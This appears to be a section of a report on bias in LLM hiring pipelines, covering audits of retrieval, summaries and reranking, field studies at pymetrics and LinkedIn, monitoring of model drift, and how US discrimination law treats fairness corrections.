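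Exclusion was high for every model. On the synthetic résumés, changing race or gender removed an average of 46% of the top five. However, replacing a name with another from the same group had nearly as large an effect. Changes unrelated to names also affected the results. In Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top five. Many of the synthetic résumés were for similar technology jobs, so small changes in similarity could easily reorder them.

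The exclusion figures therefore can't be read as rates of discrimination. Comparing the two directions of a name change gives better evidence, because instability alone should affect both about equally. In Mistral's model, changing a male name to a female one removed 63% of the top five résumés, while the reverse change removed only 28%. In the other three models, changing a female name to a male one removed more résumés than the reverse. Adding clubs, awards and volunteering that suggested the same group as the name increased the effect of changing from white to Black by 16 percentage points, but increased the effect of changing from Black to white by only 3.

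Redacting names before the search would address the response to names but not the sensitivity to spacing. Converting every résumé to one standard layout might reduce that sensitivity, although Seshadri and colleagues did not test it.

### What a summary can change

For the second stage, Seshadri and colleagues had six LLMs summarise the résumés and compared the summaries' length, readability, tone and subjectivity. In a separate test, these measures tracked recruitment staff's preferences. Up to 20% of the statistical comparisons showed a difference by race, and up to 3% showed one by gender.

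The researchers conclude that most of the pipeline's bias comes from the search. This is plausible, since a candidate the search leaves out has no later chance, but the two sets of percentages are not on the same scale. The exclusion figures are percentages of résumés and the summary figures are percentages of statistical tests, so a summary figure of 20% does not mean that the LLM described 20% of candidates less favourably.

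*Bias in the Tails* looked more closely at where summaries vary. Four LLMs wrote almost a million summaries of 1,073 synthetic résumés under names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that assessed the candidate's fit for the job. The facts and the average tone stayed largely the same across names. The differences were concentrated in a minority of the assessments. For one chief executive role, Llama credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and with "staff management" under a Black man's. A classifier that measures how far a text presents someone as taking charge scored the two sentences 0.08 and 0.90.

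To test whether such wording matters, the researchers had two of the same four models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, rate each candidate's fit from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the ratings for the eight versions of one application differed by at least two points, and how often two of those ratings fell on opposite sides of a cut-off of 6. Gemma wrote the summaries.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini: gap of 2+ points | GPT-4o-mini: different decision | Gemma: gap of 2+ points | Gemma: different decision |
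|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Assessment sentence only | 14.0% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the LLM judges read the résumés with names attached, they consistently scored some groups higher than others. This pattern nearly disappeared when they read only the assessment, which almost never contained the name. But more individual decisions then depended on the name, so *Bias in the Tails* describes the change as trading one problem for another. The factual sentences mostly made the scores more stable, which is a reason not to show recruiters a verdict without them. Human recruiters might react differently from the LLM judges.

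Much of the instability was not specific to names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly altered the assessment, the assessment also varied unusually widely between two runs with the same name. A vendor could therefore run each summary twice and send those with conflicting results to a person, without collecting demographic data.

### Re-ranking what the search returned

*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) tested whether an LLM that reorders search results can correct a crude search, and whether it helps if the model reasons about each result before deciding. Six models, three of which write out their reasoning, reordered the top 500 Wikipedia articles for each query. The researchers measured relevance and how closely the attention each group received in the top ten matched a target based on the relevant articles and world population.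 Both scores run from 0 to 1.

The best reranker raised relevance from 0.25 to 0.57 with keyword queries, but its fairness score barely changed, from 0.338 to 0.333. Across all models and settings, fairness stayed between about 0.33 and 0.35. Reasoning made no clear difference. Even with a pool in which nearly every model could fill the top ten with relevant articles, fairness remained at 0.345 to 0.353.

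One explanation is that the developers had trained the rerankers only to judge relevance, and the prompts did not mention fairness. Another is that articles often don't state the characteristics in question, such as geography. The fairness score may also be insensitive, since even very different rankings received almost the same value. The study ranked Wikipedia articles rather than job applicants, so it doesn't measure bias in hiring, but it is a reason not to assume that a better reranker is fairer.

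Ranking constraints, as explained earlier, can't make up for a search that returned too few people from a group. Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, call such a result "irrecoverably unfair" and correct the search itself:

1. Choose how many suitable candidates the later stage needs from each group.
2. Use past feedback to estimate how many suitable people a search would return from each group at every possible cut-off.
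3. Replace each estimate with a cautious lower bound.
4. For each group, retrieve the smallest number of people whose lower bound meets the target.

Suppose a vendor wants ten suitable people from each group, and half of the retrieved candidates from A are suitable but only a quarter of those from B. The vendor would need to retrieve about 20 people from A and 40 from B, plus a margin for uncertainty. The guarantee holds even if the search model is biased, because a poor model has to return more people. This creates extra work for the later stage, which gives the vendor a reason to improve its search for the group it serves worst. In tests on a standard search dataset, only the two versions of this method consistently found enough relevant items from every group. But the method is group-aware, and its target is an average over many searches, so a single vacancy could still fall short.

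*Towards FairRAG* (2026) describes a simpler rule for document search that fills about half of the retrieved places from each gender. The rule guarantees a roughly equal split but does not ensure that the retrieved documents are suitable.

Randomising the later ranking can make contacts less equal than ranking by score. Suppose a generalist appears in ten searches, each time alongside a different specialist who fits the job better, and recruiters contact only the top result. Ranking by score gives each specialist one contact and the generalist none. Tossing a coin gives the generalist five contacts on average and each specialist half a contact, which is far less equal. Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022), in *Random Isn't Always Fair*, found this effect in simulations and benchmark data when the first stage selected some items much more often than others.

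### Tests of corrected shortlists

Few experiments have applied a correction to an LLM's shortlist and counted the qualified people left out. In a small student experiment from 2026, an LLM scored 112 synthetic résumés from eight demographic groups for a software internship with 15 places. The share of qualified people left off the list differed by up to 25 percentage points between groups. Masking names, universities and locations widened this gap to 50 points, while re-ranking the original scores cut it to 11.9. Everyone shortlisted was qualified in all the conditions, so checking only the quality of the list would have missed these gaps.

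The result is only suggestive. Each group averaged 14 résumés, so one or two people could account for much of the change. The experiment also used only one model and one job. Masking may have removed a preference that was offsetting a disadvantage elsewhere in the text, but a larger experiment would have to confirm this.

Ferrara compares re-ranking methods more systematically, though without an LLM. FA\*IR reduced both the gap in exposure and the error in the ranking. EPIRA, which makes just enough swaps to bring the exposure gap below a threshold, closed the gap without reducing the error. Ferrara notes that this is to be expected from a method that optimises exposure directly. A vendor can therefore meet its exposure target without correcting the errors that ranked particular people too low.

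FACTER, a method published in 2025, monitors an LLM's recommendations and tries to repair them through the prompt. It gives each recommendation a score that rises when the recommendation is inaccurate or differs from those for similar users in other groups. Scores above a threshold count as violations. After repeated violations, the software adds an instruction to the prompt, such as to avoid recommending romance films to women. It also moves the threshold $Q$ towards the violating score $S$:

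$$Q_{\text{new}}=0.95\,Q+0.05\,S$$

If the threshold is 1.00 and a recommendation scores 1.60, the threshold rises to 1.03. A later recommendation that scores 1.02 then doesn't count as a violation, although it would have under the old threshold.

*Reproducing FACTER* tested how much of the method's success comes from this movement. Llama 3 8B re-ranked fixed lists of 40 films, with the following results:

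| Method | Violations, moving threshold | Violations, fixed threshold | Change when the user's group changes | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | – | 61.3 | 0.533 | 0.466 |
| One fixed fairness instruction | – | 55.7 | 0.534 | 0.456 |
| FACTER | 7.7 | 60.3 | 0.553 | 0.438 |

FACTER had few violations left when measured against its own moving threshold, but about as many as the neutral prompt when measured against a fixed one. Its recommendations also changed slightly more with the user's group than the neutral prompt's did. The repeated repairs achieved no more than a single fairness instruction, which itself did little. The researchers could not reconstruct every detail of the original experiment, and recommending films is very different from screening job applications. But the same problem could affect any hiring system that resets its violation threshold using its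 own recent decisions, so a vendor should keep a fixed threshold for its audits.

### Whether the better candidate ranks higher

Re-ranking also assumes that the LLM can identify the strongest people within each group. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* tested this by taking a résumé that met a job's requirements and adding or removing one, two or three relevant qualifications. The table shows how often each model picked the better version. Where there are two figures, they are for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

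| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 97%, 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 93%, 98% | 98%, 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66%, 73% | 84%, 93% | 91%, 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 66%, 77% | 76%, 88% |

In most of the errors, the models refused to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate. Llama 3.3 70B refused in 94% of the cases it got wrong, which is how it could score below the 50% expected from guessing. Refusing is reasonable if a person then reviews the pair, but to produce a ranked list, the vendor would also need a fair rule for breaking these ties.

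A ranking constraint is most likely to swap candidates near the cut-off, who are usually the closest in quality. On real résumés from an online forum, accuracy fell by a further 9 percentage points on average. The synthetic pairs were also easier than many real choices, because one candidate had all the other's qualifications and more. Recruiters often have to weigh one person's experience against another's degree, and the test has no correct answer for such cases.

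*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that when models had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, several picked white men least often, while GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The pattern varied by job and shrank or reversed for a German-speaking sales role, so one re-ranking rule may not suit every job.

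## Evidence from deployed systems

Vendors rarely let outsiders examine their decisions, so most evidence on LLM hiring comes from invented applicant files and public datasets. Two large studies measured the outcomes of hiring software in real use, one at a screening company and one in LinkedIn's candidate search. Neither system used an LLM to score people, but both included a fairness correction.

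### One vendor and 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million people used it to submit 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database by how they played. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a "recommend", and the rest, 41.8% on average, got a "do not recommend". The researchers could not observe what employers did with a negative recommendation, but they treat it as a rejection because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, too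 many for people to read.

With all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, for Black relative to white applicants, is 0.525/0.583 = 0.90, well above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. The company's researchers had earlier reported a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio for each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

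| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Members of the group who applied to at least one such position | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to such positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Grouping positions by occupation still hid most of these disparities. Only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

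About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did. They therefore expect their figures to understate the problem. The estimate of extra recommendations could still be somewhat too high, because chance helps push some positions over the threshold and exaggerates their gaps.

The pymetrics models used neither résumés nor names as input, so the study provides no direct evidence about how LLMs treat either. It does show that large group disparities can arise when the input contains no explicit demographic information, as is the case for an LLM given redacted résumés. The vendor aimed to remove adverse impact from every model before use, and a company-funded inspection of seven models had confirmed that their training included a constraint for this purpose. Bommasani and colleagues did not test why disparities appeared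 anyway. One possible reason is that a model can meet the constraint on its training data but not on the people who later apply for a particular job.

The records don't show how much of the disparity the software caused. They contain no independent measure of applicants' ability, so the ratios are group disparities, not counterfactual gaps. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article by the researchers for Stanford's AI institute (HAI), states that these tools "increase racial bias". That claim requires evidence of whom the same employers would have chosen without the software, which the study lacks.

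### How a pooled correction can leave each job unequal

The Stanford article describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out in the average. A correction fitted to that average can also miss the difference between jobs. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants for a warehouse job and 100 for a finance job. The vendor finds that B's overall selection rate is 15 percentage points too low and lowers B's cut-off enough to raise its rate by 15 points in each job.

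| Selection rates, A / B | Warehouse | Finance | Both jobs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 50% / 50% | 50% / 20% | 50% / 35% |
| After the correction | 50% / 65% | 50% / 35% | 50% / 50% |

The overall ratio is now exactly 1, but both jobs fail the four-fifths test. The finance job still has a ratio of 0.70 against B, and the warehouse job, which had equal rates before, has a ratio of 0.77 against A. Using a single calibration curve for each group across all jobs can cause the same problem. Fitting a separate correction for each job avoids it but requires enough applicants for each job. The pymetrics results suggest that combining jobs by broad occupation may not be a safe compromise.

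Sharing a vendor also links one employer's rejections to another's. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than independent decisions would produce. In the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, by contrast, rejections across 108 employers were consistent with independent decisions. Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company, so one poor result could hurt several applications. The data don't show whether some of the people who got no recommendations simply suited none of the jobs. But when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. Vendors that build on the same LLM could create similar links, although this study did not test that.

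### LinkedIn's field test

LinkedIn provides the main historical evidence that a ranking constraint can work at scale. In 2018, Geyik and colleagues ran a three-week test on hundreds of thousands of LinkedIn Recruiter users. A random half got candidate lists ordered only by a machine-learning model's scores, while the other half got lists that the greedy algorithm had re-ranked by gender. The target for each search was the share of men and women among everyone who matched the recruiter's criteria.

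| Measure | Score only | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | – | No significant change |
| Messages that got a positive reply | – | No significant change |

A search counted as representative if both genders met their minimum in the first n results, for every n. Skew is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a gender's share of the top 100 to its target share, and the table gives it for the more under-represented gender. A skew of −0.259 means this gender had about 77% of its target. For example, if women made up 40% of matching candidates, about 31 of the top 100 would be women before re-ranking and almost 40 after.

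LinkedIn assigned recruiters at random, so the re-ranking caused the change in the lists. Both message counts stayed within 1% of their previous level, and LinkedIn extended the method to all Recruiter users. But the published results don't break down messages by gender, so recruiters may have contacted more women and fewer men, or the same people as before. The test also did not measure interviews or hires. It used the recruiter's criteria unchanged, so a search whose requirements excluded most women could still count as representative.

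Geyik and colleagues changed the ranking instead of the model because re-ranking works with any model that produces scores and can run after other business rules, such as one that removes people who already work at the recruiter's company. They also expected the models and features to keep changing, which would make a correction inside the model harder to maintain. They describe re-ranking as a fail-safe that can complement better training data.

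### Laboratory evidence on human reviewers

The effect of a fairer list on selections depends on the people who use it. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) tested a variant of LinkedIn's algorithm with 1,079 online participants who played employers. They generally selected a smaller share of under-represented candidates when the ranking was unadjusted. The size of the effect depended on the job and on which candidates were in the list, so LinkedIn's gain in representation would not necessarily produce an equal gain in selections.

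Human review is also often the last control on a biased model. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Their experiment tested how well 528 online participants resisted biased recommendations, and it yielded 1,526 usable decisions.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two belonged to one other racial group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and served as an attention check. Participants who passed the check therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The recommendations were simulated. The moderate level of bias was based on how three real embedding models ranked résumés, while the severe level recommended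 only one group. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose both white candidates and one from the other group.

| Recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
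| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost unchanged. For high-status jobs, the simulated system in the moderate condition favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. When the bias was severe, participants corrected only about 10 to 15 percentage points of it.

Considering the recommendations unimportant did not reliably protect participants from bias in them. Among participants who held this view, severe bias that matched common stereotypes moved choices by an average of 4 percentage points, while equally severe bias that ran against the stereotypes moved them by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was easier to notice. If so, reviewers may be least able to catch the bias in favor of Black or female candidates that many current models show.

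Taking an implicit association test before the résumé task shifted choices against the stereotypes by about 13 percentage points. The test, which resembles workplace bias training, measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that such training reduces bias.

The setting probably made people more willing to follow the advice than recruiters would be. Most participants were not hiring professionals, and because the four candidates were equally good, the résumés gave them no reason to disagree. A recruiter might overrule the software after seeing it pass over a much stronger candidate. But candidates near a cut-off are often similar in quality, so the recommendation may be a reviewer's main reason to prefer one. The round without recommendations also always came first, so practice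 could have affected how later rounds compared with it.

Neither the field records nor the laboratory results can establish how much a biased model changes who gets hired. Bommasani and colleagues observed real applicants but had no comparison without the software. Wilson and colleagues could isolate the effect of the advice, but only on volunteers who faced no consequences. An employer could measure the effect on hiring by randomly assigning recruiters to see original recommendations, corrected ones or none, and recording interviews and hires for each group.

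### When a model changes under the same name

Even a correction that works in deployment may stop working when the provider changes the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 model calls in all. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The founder's name, pronouns and university varied, while the pitch stayed the same.

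Facchini focused on the extra money that models gave to founders from elite universities such as Harvard. This preference is large and appears in every model, which makes changes easier to detect, although it is not discrimination against a protected group and may be justified. The table gives results for GPT-4.1, requested by the same dated model name each time. Each figure is the difference in the average amount offered, divided by the standard deviation.

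| Effect on the amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| Female founder | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| French name, compared with white American | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of nine such effects found a significant change over the year (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. The prompts were identical, but the 2025 responses did not record which model answered, so Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or substituted another model.

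The successors of the models audited in 2025 still preferred founders from elite universities, but showed it in different ways. DeepSeek's older model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. In its successor, the gap in funding rates was 33 points, while the gap in amounts was only about €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. DeepSeek's preference for female founders also rose, from 0.19 to 0.54 standard deviations. Facchini tested most successors a year after the originals, so the effect of replacing a model is hard to separate from the effect of time. Only the two OpenAI models ran on the same day. Their overall patterns differed significantly, but the change in the elite preference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

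Customers may get little warning. OpenAI and Mistral both say they give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but each gave three months' notice for a model in the study. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name kept working, and Google announced the change in its changelog. None of the providers' standard contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids this problem because it decides when to update.

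### What has to be refitted

Suppose a vendor had raised Black candidates' acceptance rate by 2.12 percentage points to cancel the gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo. If the vendor then switched to GPT-4o-mini, which already favoured Black names by 0.61 points, keeping the adjustment would widen that advantage to 2.73 points.

Separate cut-offs can fail more severely. Suppose an old model scores the same 200 applicants, giving A's strong and weak candidates 0.8 and 0.2 but B's only 0.4 and 0.1. The vendor compensates with a cut-off of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, which selects 50 and 20 people. A new version then gives strong candidates 0.8 and weak ones 0.35 in both groups, so the old cut-offs select the same 50 people from A but all 100 from B.

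Controls that use only the order of candidates would still work after this particular change. If the vendor had instead taken the 20 highest-scoring people from B, it would have selected the same people as before. A ranking constraint with fixed proportions is robust for the same reason, as long as the new model still orders people correctly within each group. Redaction keeps names out of the input to any model version, although the new model may respond differently to the remaining proxies or refuse more files.

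For any new version, the vendor also has to refit its calibration curves, recompute the directions for activation editing, and audit its anti-bias prompt again.

### Monitoring after deployment

Facchini recommends requesting a fixed model version where one is available, recording which model answered each request, and treating any retirement notice or redirect as a reason for a new audit. Such triggers are not enough by themselves. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks with no change in the recorded version. Facchini repeated each model only once and can't rule out ordinary variation, but a vendor would want to notice a change of that size. Regular tests are therefore necessary as well:

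1. Keep a fixed set of matched files, with the exact prompt, settings and answer format. Run it at least twice on the current version to measure ordinary variation.
2. Repeat it on a schedule and after every announced change. Check scores, shortlist decisions and the final ranking, since bias can move from one to another.
3. Compare live scores and selection rates by job and group with those from before the change. This needs no data on who turned out to be qualified, so it can reveal a shift within days if enough people apply.
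4. Before switching versions, run past applicants with known outcomes through the new model, and refit the calibration curves and cut-offs on its scores.
5. Audit the whole pipeline again with the new settings, and keep the old version available until it passes, if the provider allows this.

The test has to stay the same between audits because its format can affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran describe a benchmark on charitable aid in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. They found no ranking penalty of that size in hiring. Still, a vendor that changed formats could mistake the effect of the new format for a change in the model.

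Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use LLMs to generate matched résumés, because writing them by hand is too slow for systems that vendors retrain often. Their software compares nine measures with preset limits and marks each result as pass, investigate or fail. In their demonstration, even the neutral version of the files produced a borderline result, so a vendor needs to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. They recommend generating the résumés with one family of models and scoring them with another, because a model may favour its own style.

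The audit also has to be large enough to detect small changes. With 5,400 calls per run, Facchini could reliably detect changes of about 0.10 standard deviations in the effects of gender and education, and 0.16 to 0.17 in the effects of origin. A vendor that tests a few dozen files would miss changes this small.

The limit that triggers an investigation needs to be calibrated for each deployment. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that a limit tuned on one dataset transferred poorly to another, and recommends setting it on a labelled sample each time. If the limit is too strict, reviewers get more cases than they can examine, and if it is too loose, the audit misses real harm.

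## What discrimination law allows

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that has unequal effects and lacks a sufficient business reason. The two rules can conflict, since the most direct way to remove an unequal effect, such as setting a separate cut-off for each group, treats individuals differently because of their group.

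The two rules roughly match the two measurements of bias. A counterfactual gap suggests disparate treatment, since only the group signal changed, while a low ratio of selection rates suggests disparate impact. But an employer may not know that its LLM marks down female names, and a plaintiff would have to persuade a court that the employer rejected her because of sex.

### The ban on adjusting test scores

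Title VII's main employment rules are in 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2. Subsection (a) forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Under subsection (m), a practice is generally unlawful if one of these traits was a motivating factor, even if there were others. Subsection (l), which Congress added in 1991, prohibits adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of these traits when selecting or referring candidates. Separate statutes cover age and disability.

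Congress passed the ban in response to race-norming. Public employment offices used an aptitude test and converted each person's score to a percentile within their own racial group, so two people with the same raw score could get different percentiles. Before the ban, a committee of the National Academies had recommended that score adjustments, possibly of this kind, continue to be used in referrals. Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* shows why employers found adjustment attractive. If an employer selects 10% of the majority group, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between the groups' scores is enough to produce adverse impact. The text also distinguishes adjustments that serve social goals from technical ones that correct for a test predicting performance differently in different groups.

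Subsection (l) contains no exception for technical adjustments such as group-specific calibration. When an LLM scores group B's strong candidates too low, as in the earlier example, a vendor could fit a calibration curve to B alone or lower B's cut-off. If B is a racial group and the LLM's score counts as a test, the text prohibits both methods, even though they only correct an error.

A vendor could reply that an uncalibrated number is not yet a test result, so fitting the calibration curve is part of building the test. This argument is most appealing when the model itself scored the group too low, because the correction then gives matching files the same score. But the software must still look up each applicant's race to produce the score, which could lead to a claim under subsections (a) and (m).

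Ranking quotas have the same problem, since they move people up or down a list because of their group. A platform that re-ranks people who never applied, as LinkedIn did, could argue that it is widening a recruiter's outreach and not selecting anyone, but subsection (l) covers "candidates" as well as applicants, and referral as well as selection. An employer can't argue that Title VII required the quota, because under subsection (j) the statute doesn't require preferences to correct an imbalance.

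Voluntary affirmative action is a possible defence to a discrimination claim. In 1979 and 1987 the Supreme Court upheld plans that addressed a marked imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. On 30 June 2026 the EEOC withdrew its guidance on such plans, which it considered inconsistent with Title VII, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. The withdrawal does not overrule the Court, but it makes relying on those decisions riskier.

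### Whether an LLM score is a test

Section 2000e-2 does not define "test", and courts have not settled whether the word covers a score that an LLM gives a résumé. The argument for including these scores is that employers use them like exam scores, comparing each candidate's number with a cut-off. If résumé scores were exempt, an employer could avoid the ban by replacing its exam with an LLM. The argument is stronger when the LLM grades interview answers or a work sample.

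On the other side, someone who uploads a résumé is not taking a test in the ordinary sense. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines already used a broader term, "selection procedure", which includes interviews and application forms. Congress chose the narrower word "test" in 1991, when it was targeting how a standardised exam was scored.

A vendor that won this argument would gain little, because subsections (a) and (m) apply whether or not the score is a test. Denying that it is a test could also deprive the employer of a defence, because subsection (h) protects employers that act on a professionally developed ability test, provided they do not design or use it to discriminate. An employer that relied on this protection could hardly deny that subsection (l) applies.

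### Choosing a model before deployment

Suppose a vendor tests two models on records of the 200 applicants, and each selects 70 people, 56 of them qualified. The first selects 50 from A and 20 from B. The second makes better use of work samples and selects 40 from A and 30 from B, which raises the ratio of selection rates from 0.4 to 0.75 without reducing the number of qualified people selected. Once deployed, the second model scores everyone by the same rule and doesn't need an applicant's group as an input.

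Two court decisions support this approach. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), the county gave police candidates an exam with 25 parts but counted only nine, which reduced the racial disparity while keeping the exam valid. A federal appeals court found no violation of subsection (l), because the county scored everyone the same way. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because of their racial disparity. But the Court added that an employer may consider how to design a test to give everyone a fair opportunity, as long as it does so before giving the test.

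It therefore matters when a vendor compares models. Comparing them on past applicants is closer to designing a test, but a vendor that scores this year's applicants, dislikes the result and switches models is closer to what New Haven did, because identifiable people lose places they had won.

A plaintiff could argue that race still motivated even the earlier choice, and subsection (m) applies to "any employment practice". An applicant whom only the first model would have selected could claim to have lost an interview because of race. The claim would be more persuasive if the vendor had accepted lower accuracy, or had trained hundreds of variants and kept the one that came closest to a target proportion. Neither court decision involved machine learning, so a later court could distinguish both.

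Keeping the first model also carries a risk, because under subsection (k) a plaintiff can win by demonstrating an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. A vendor's own comparison could provide evidence of such an alternative.

The table shows how these rules apply to the main methods as of December 2026. Where no court has ruled on a method, the last column is an inference from the statute.

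| Method | When it uses group membership | Likely position under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction; the same activation edit for every file | Not in decisions about applicants | Hard to attack as disparate treatment |
| One calibration curve and one cut-off for everyone | Only to measure results | Hard to attack as disparate treatment |
| Reweighted data or a fairness penalty | During training | Unsettled; resembles test design, but group membership motivates the change |
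| Separate calibration curves or cut-offs | In every decision | Prohibited if the score is a test, and probably disparate treatment if it is not |
| Ranking quota | In every list | High risk, unless a valid affirmative action plan covers it |
| Bonus based on an inferred group | In every decision, as a guess | Probably no safer than using recorded membership |

A group-blind rule can also reduce a disparity by relying less on small differences in scores. Under the EEOC's 2003 text of the Uniform Guidelines, cut-offs should normally reflect acceptable proficiency in the job. If ranking people has a greater adverse impact than passing or failing them, the employer needs enough evidence to justify the ranking. The ten candidates in the ranking example scored from 0.72 to 0.90. If a score of 0.70 shows acceptable proficiency, all ten pass, and listing them in random order gives both groups equal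 exposure on average. However, the employer gives up any information the higher scores provided about performance.

### Unequal effects in hiring

A disparate impact case has three steps, according to an EEOC document. The plaintiff first shows, usually with statistics, that a practice has a substantial adverse impact on a group. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer proves this, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

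The plaintiff normally has to identify the particular practice that caused the impact, but may challenge the whole process if its parts can't be separated. If a pipeline logs its search, scores and cut-offs separately, each can be analysed. That might not be possible when one LLM agent finds, compares and ranks candidates in a single run.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that balanced promotion results did not excuse an employer's use of a test that screened out Black candidates. An employer whose search excludes qualified women therefore remains exposed to liability, even if a later ranking constraint restores their share of the shortlist.

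The federal government now reads the law much more narrowly. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers into race-based decisions. Knappenberger reports the details for Courthouse News in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026). In the office's view:

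- a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and selection procedures are presumed to be job-related;
- the plaintiff must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors;
- any alternative must serve the employer's purpose equally well.

On this reading, an employer could defend most LLM screens fairly easily. But the opinion does not bind courts or amend Title VII, and private plaintiffs can still sue. States also continue to enforce their own laws. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general affirmed in guidance that existing civil rights protections in employment and lending remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

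### Lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and receipt of public assistance, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Lenders generally can't ask applicants for their race, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is mortgages, for which federal rules require lenders to collect race, ethnicity and sex for monitoring. A mortgage lender can therefore audit its LLM with this data, while a credit card company usually has to infer applicants' groups, which introduces errors. A CFPB rule that took effect on 30 June 2026 will require small-business lenders to collect similar data from 1 January 2028.

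Having demographic data for monitoring does not permit a lender to set a separate cut-off for each race. ECOA allows special purpose credit programs, which can reserve credit for disadvantaged groups. But since 21 July 2026, for-profit lenders' programs can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change.

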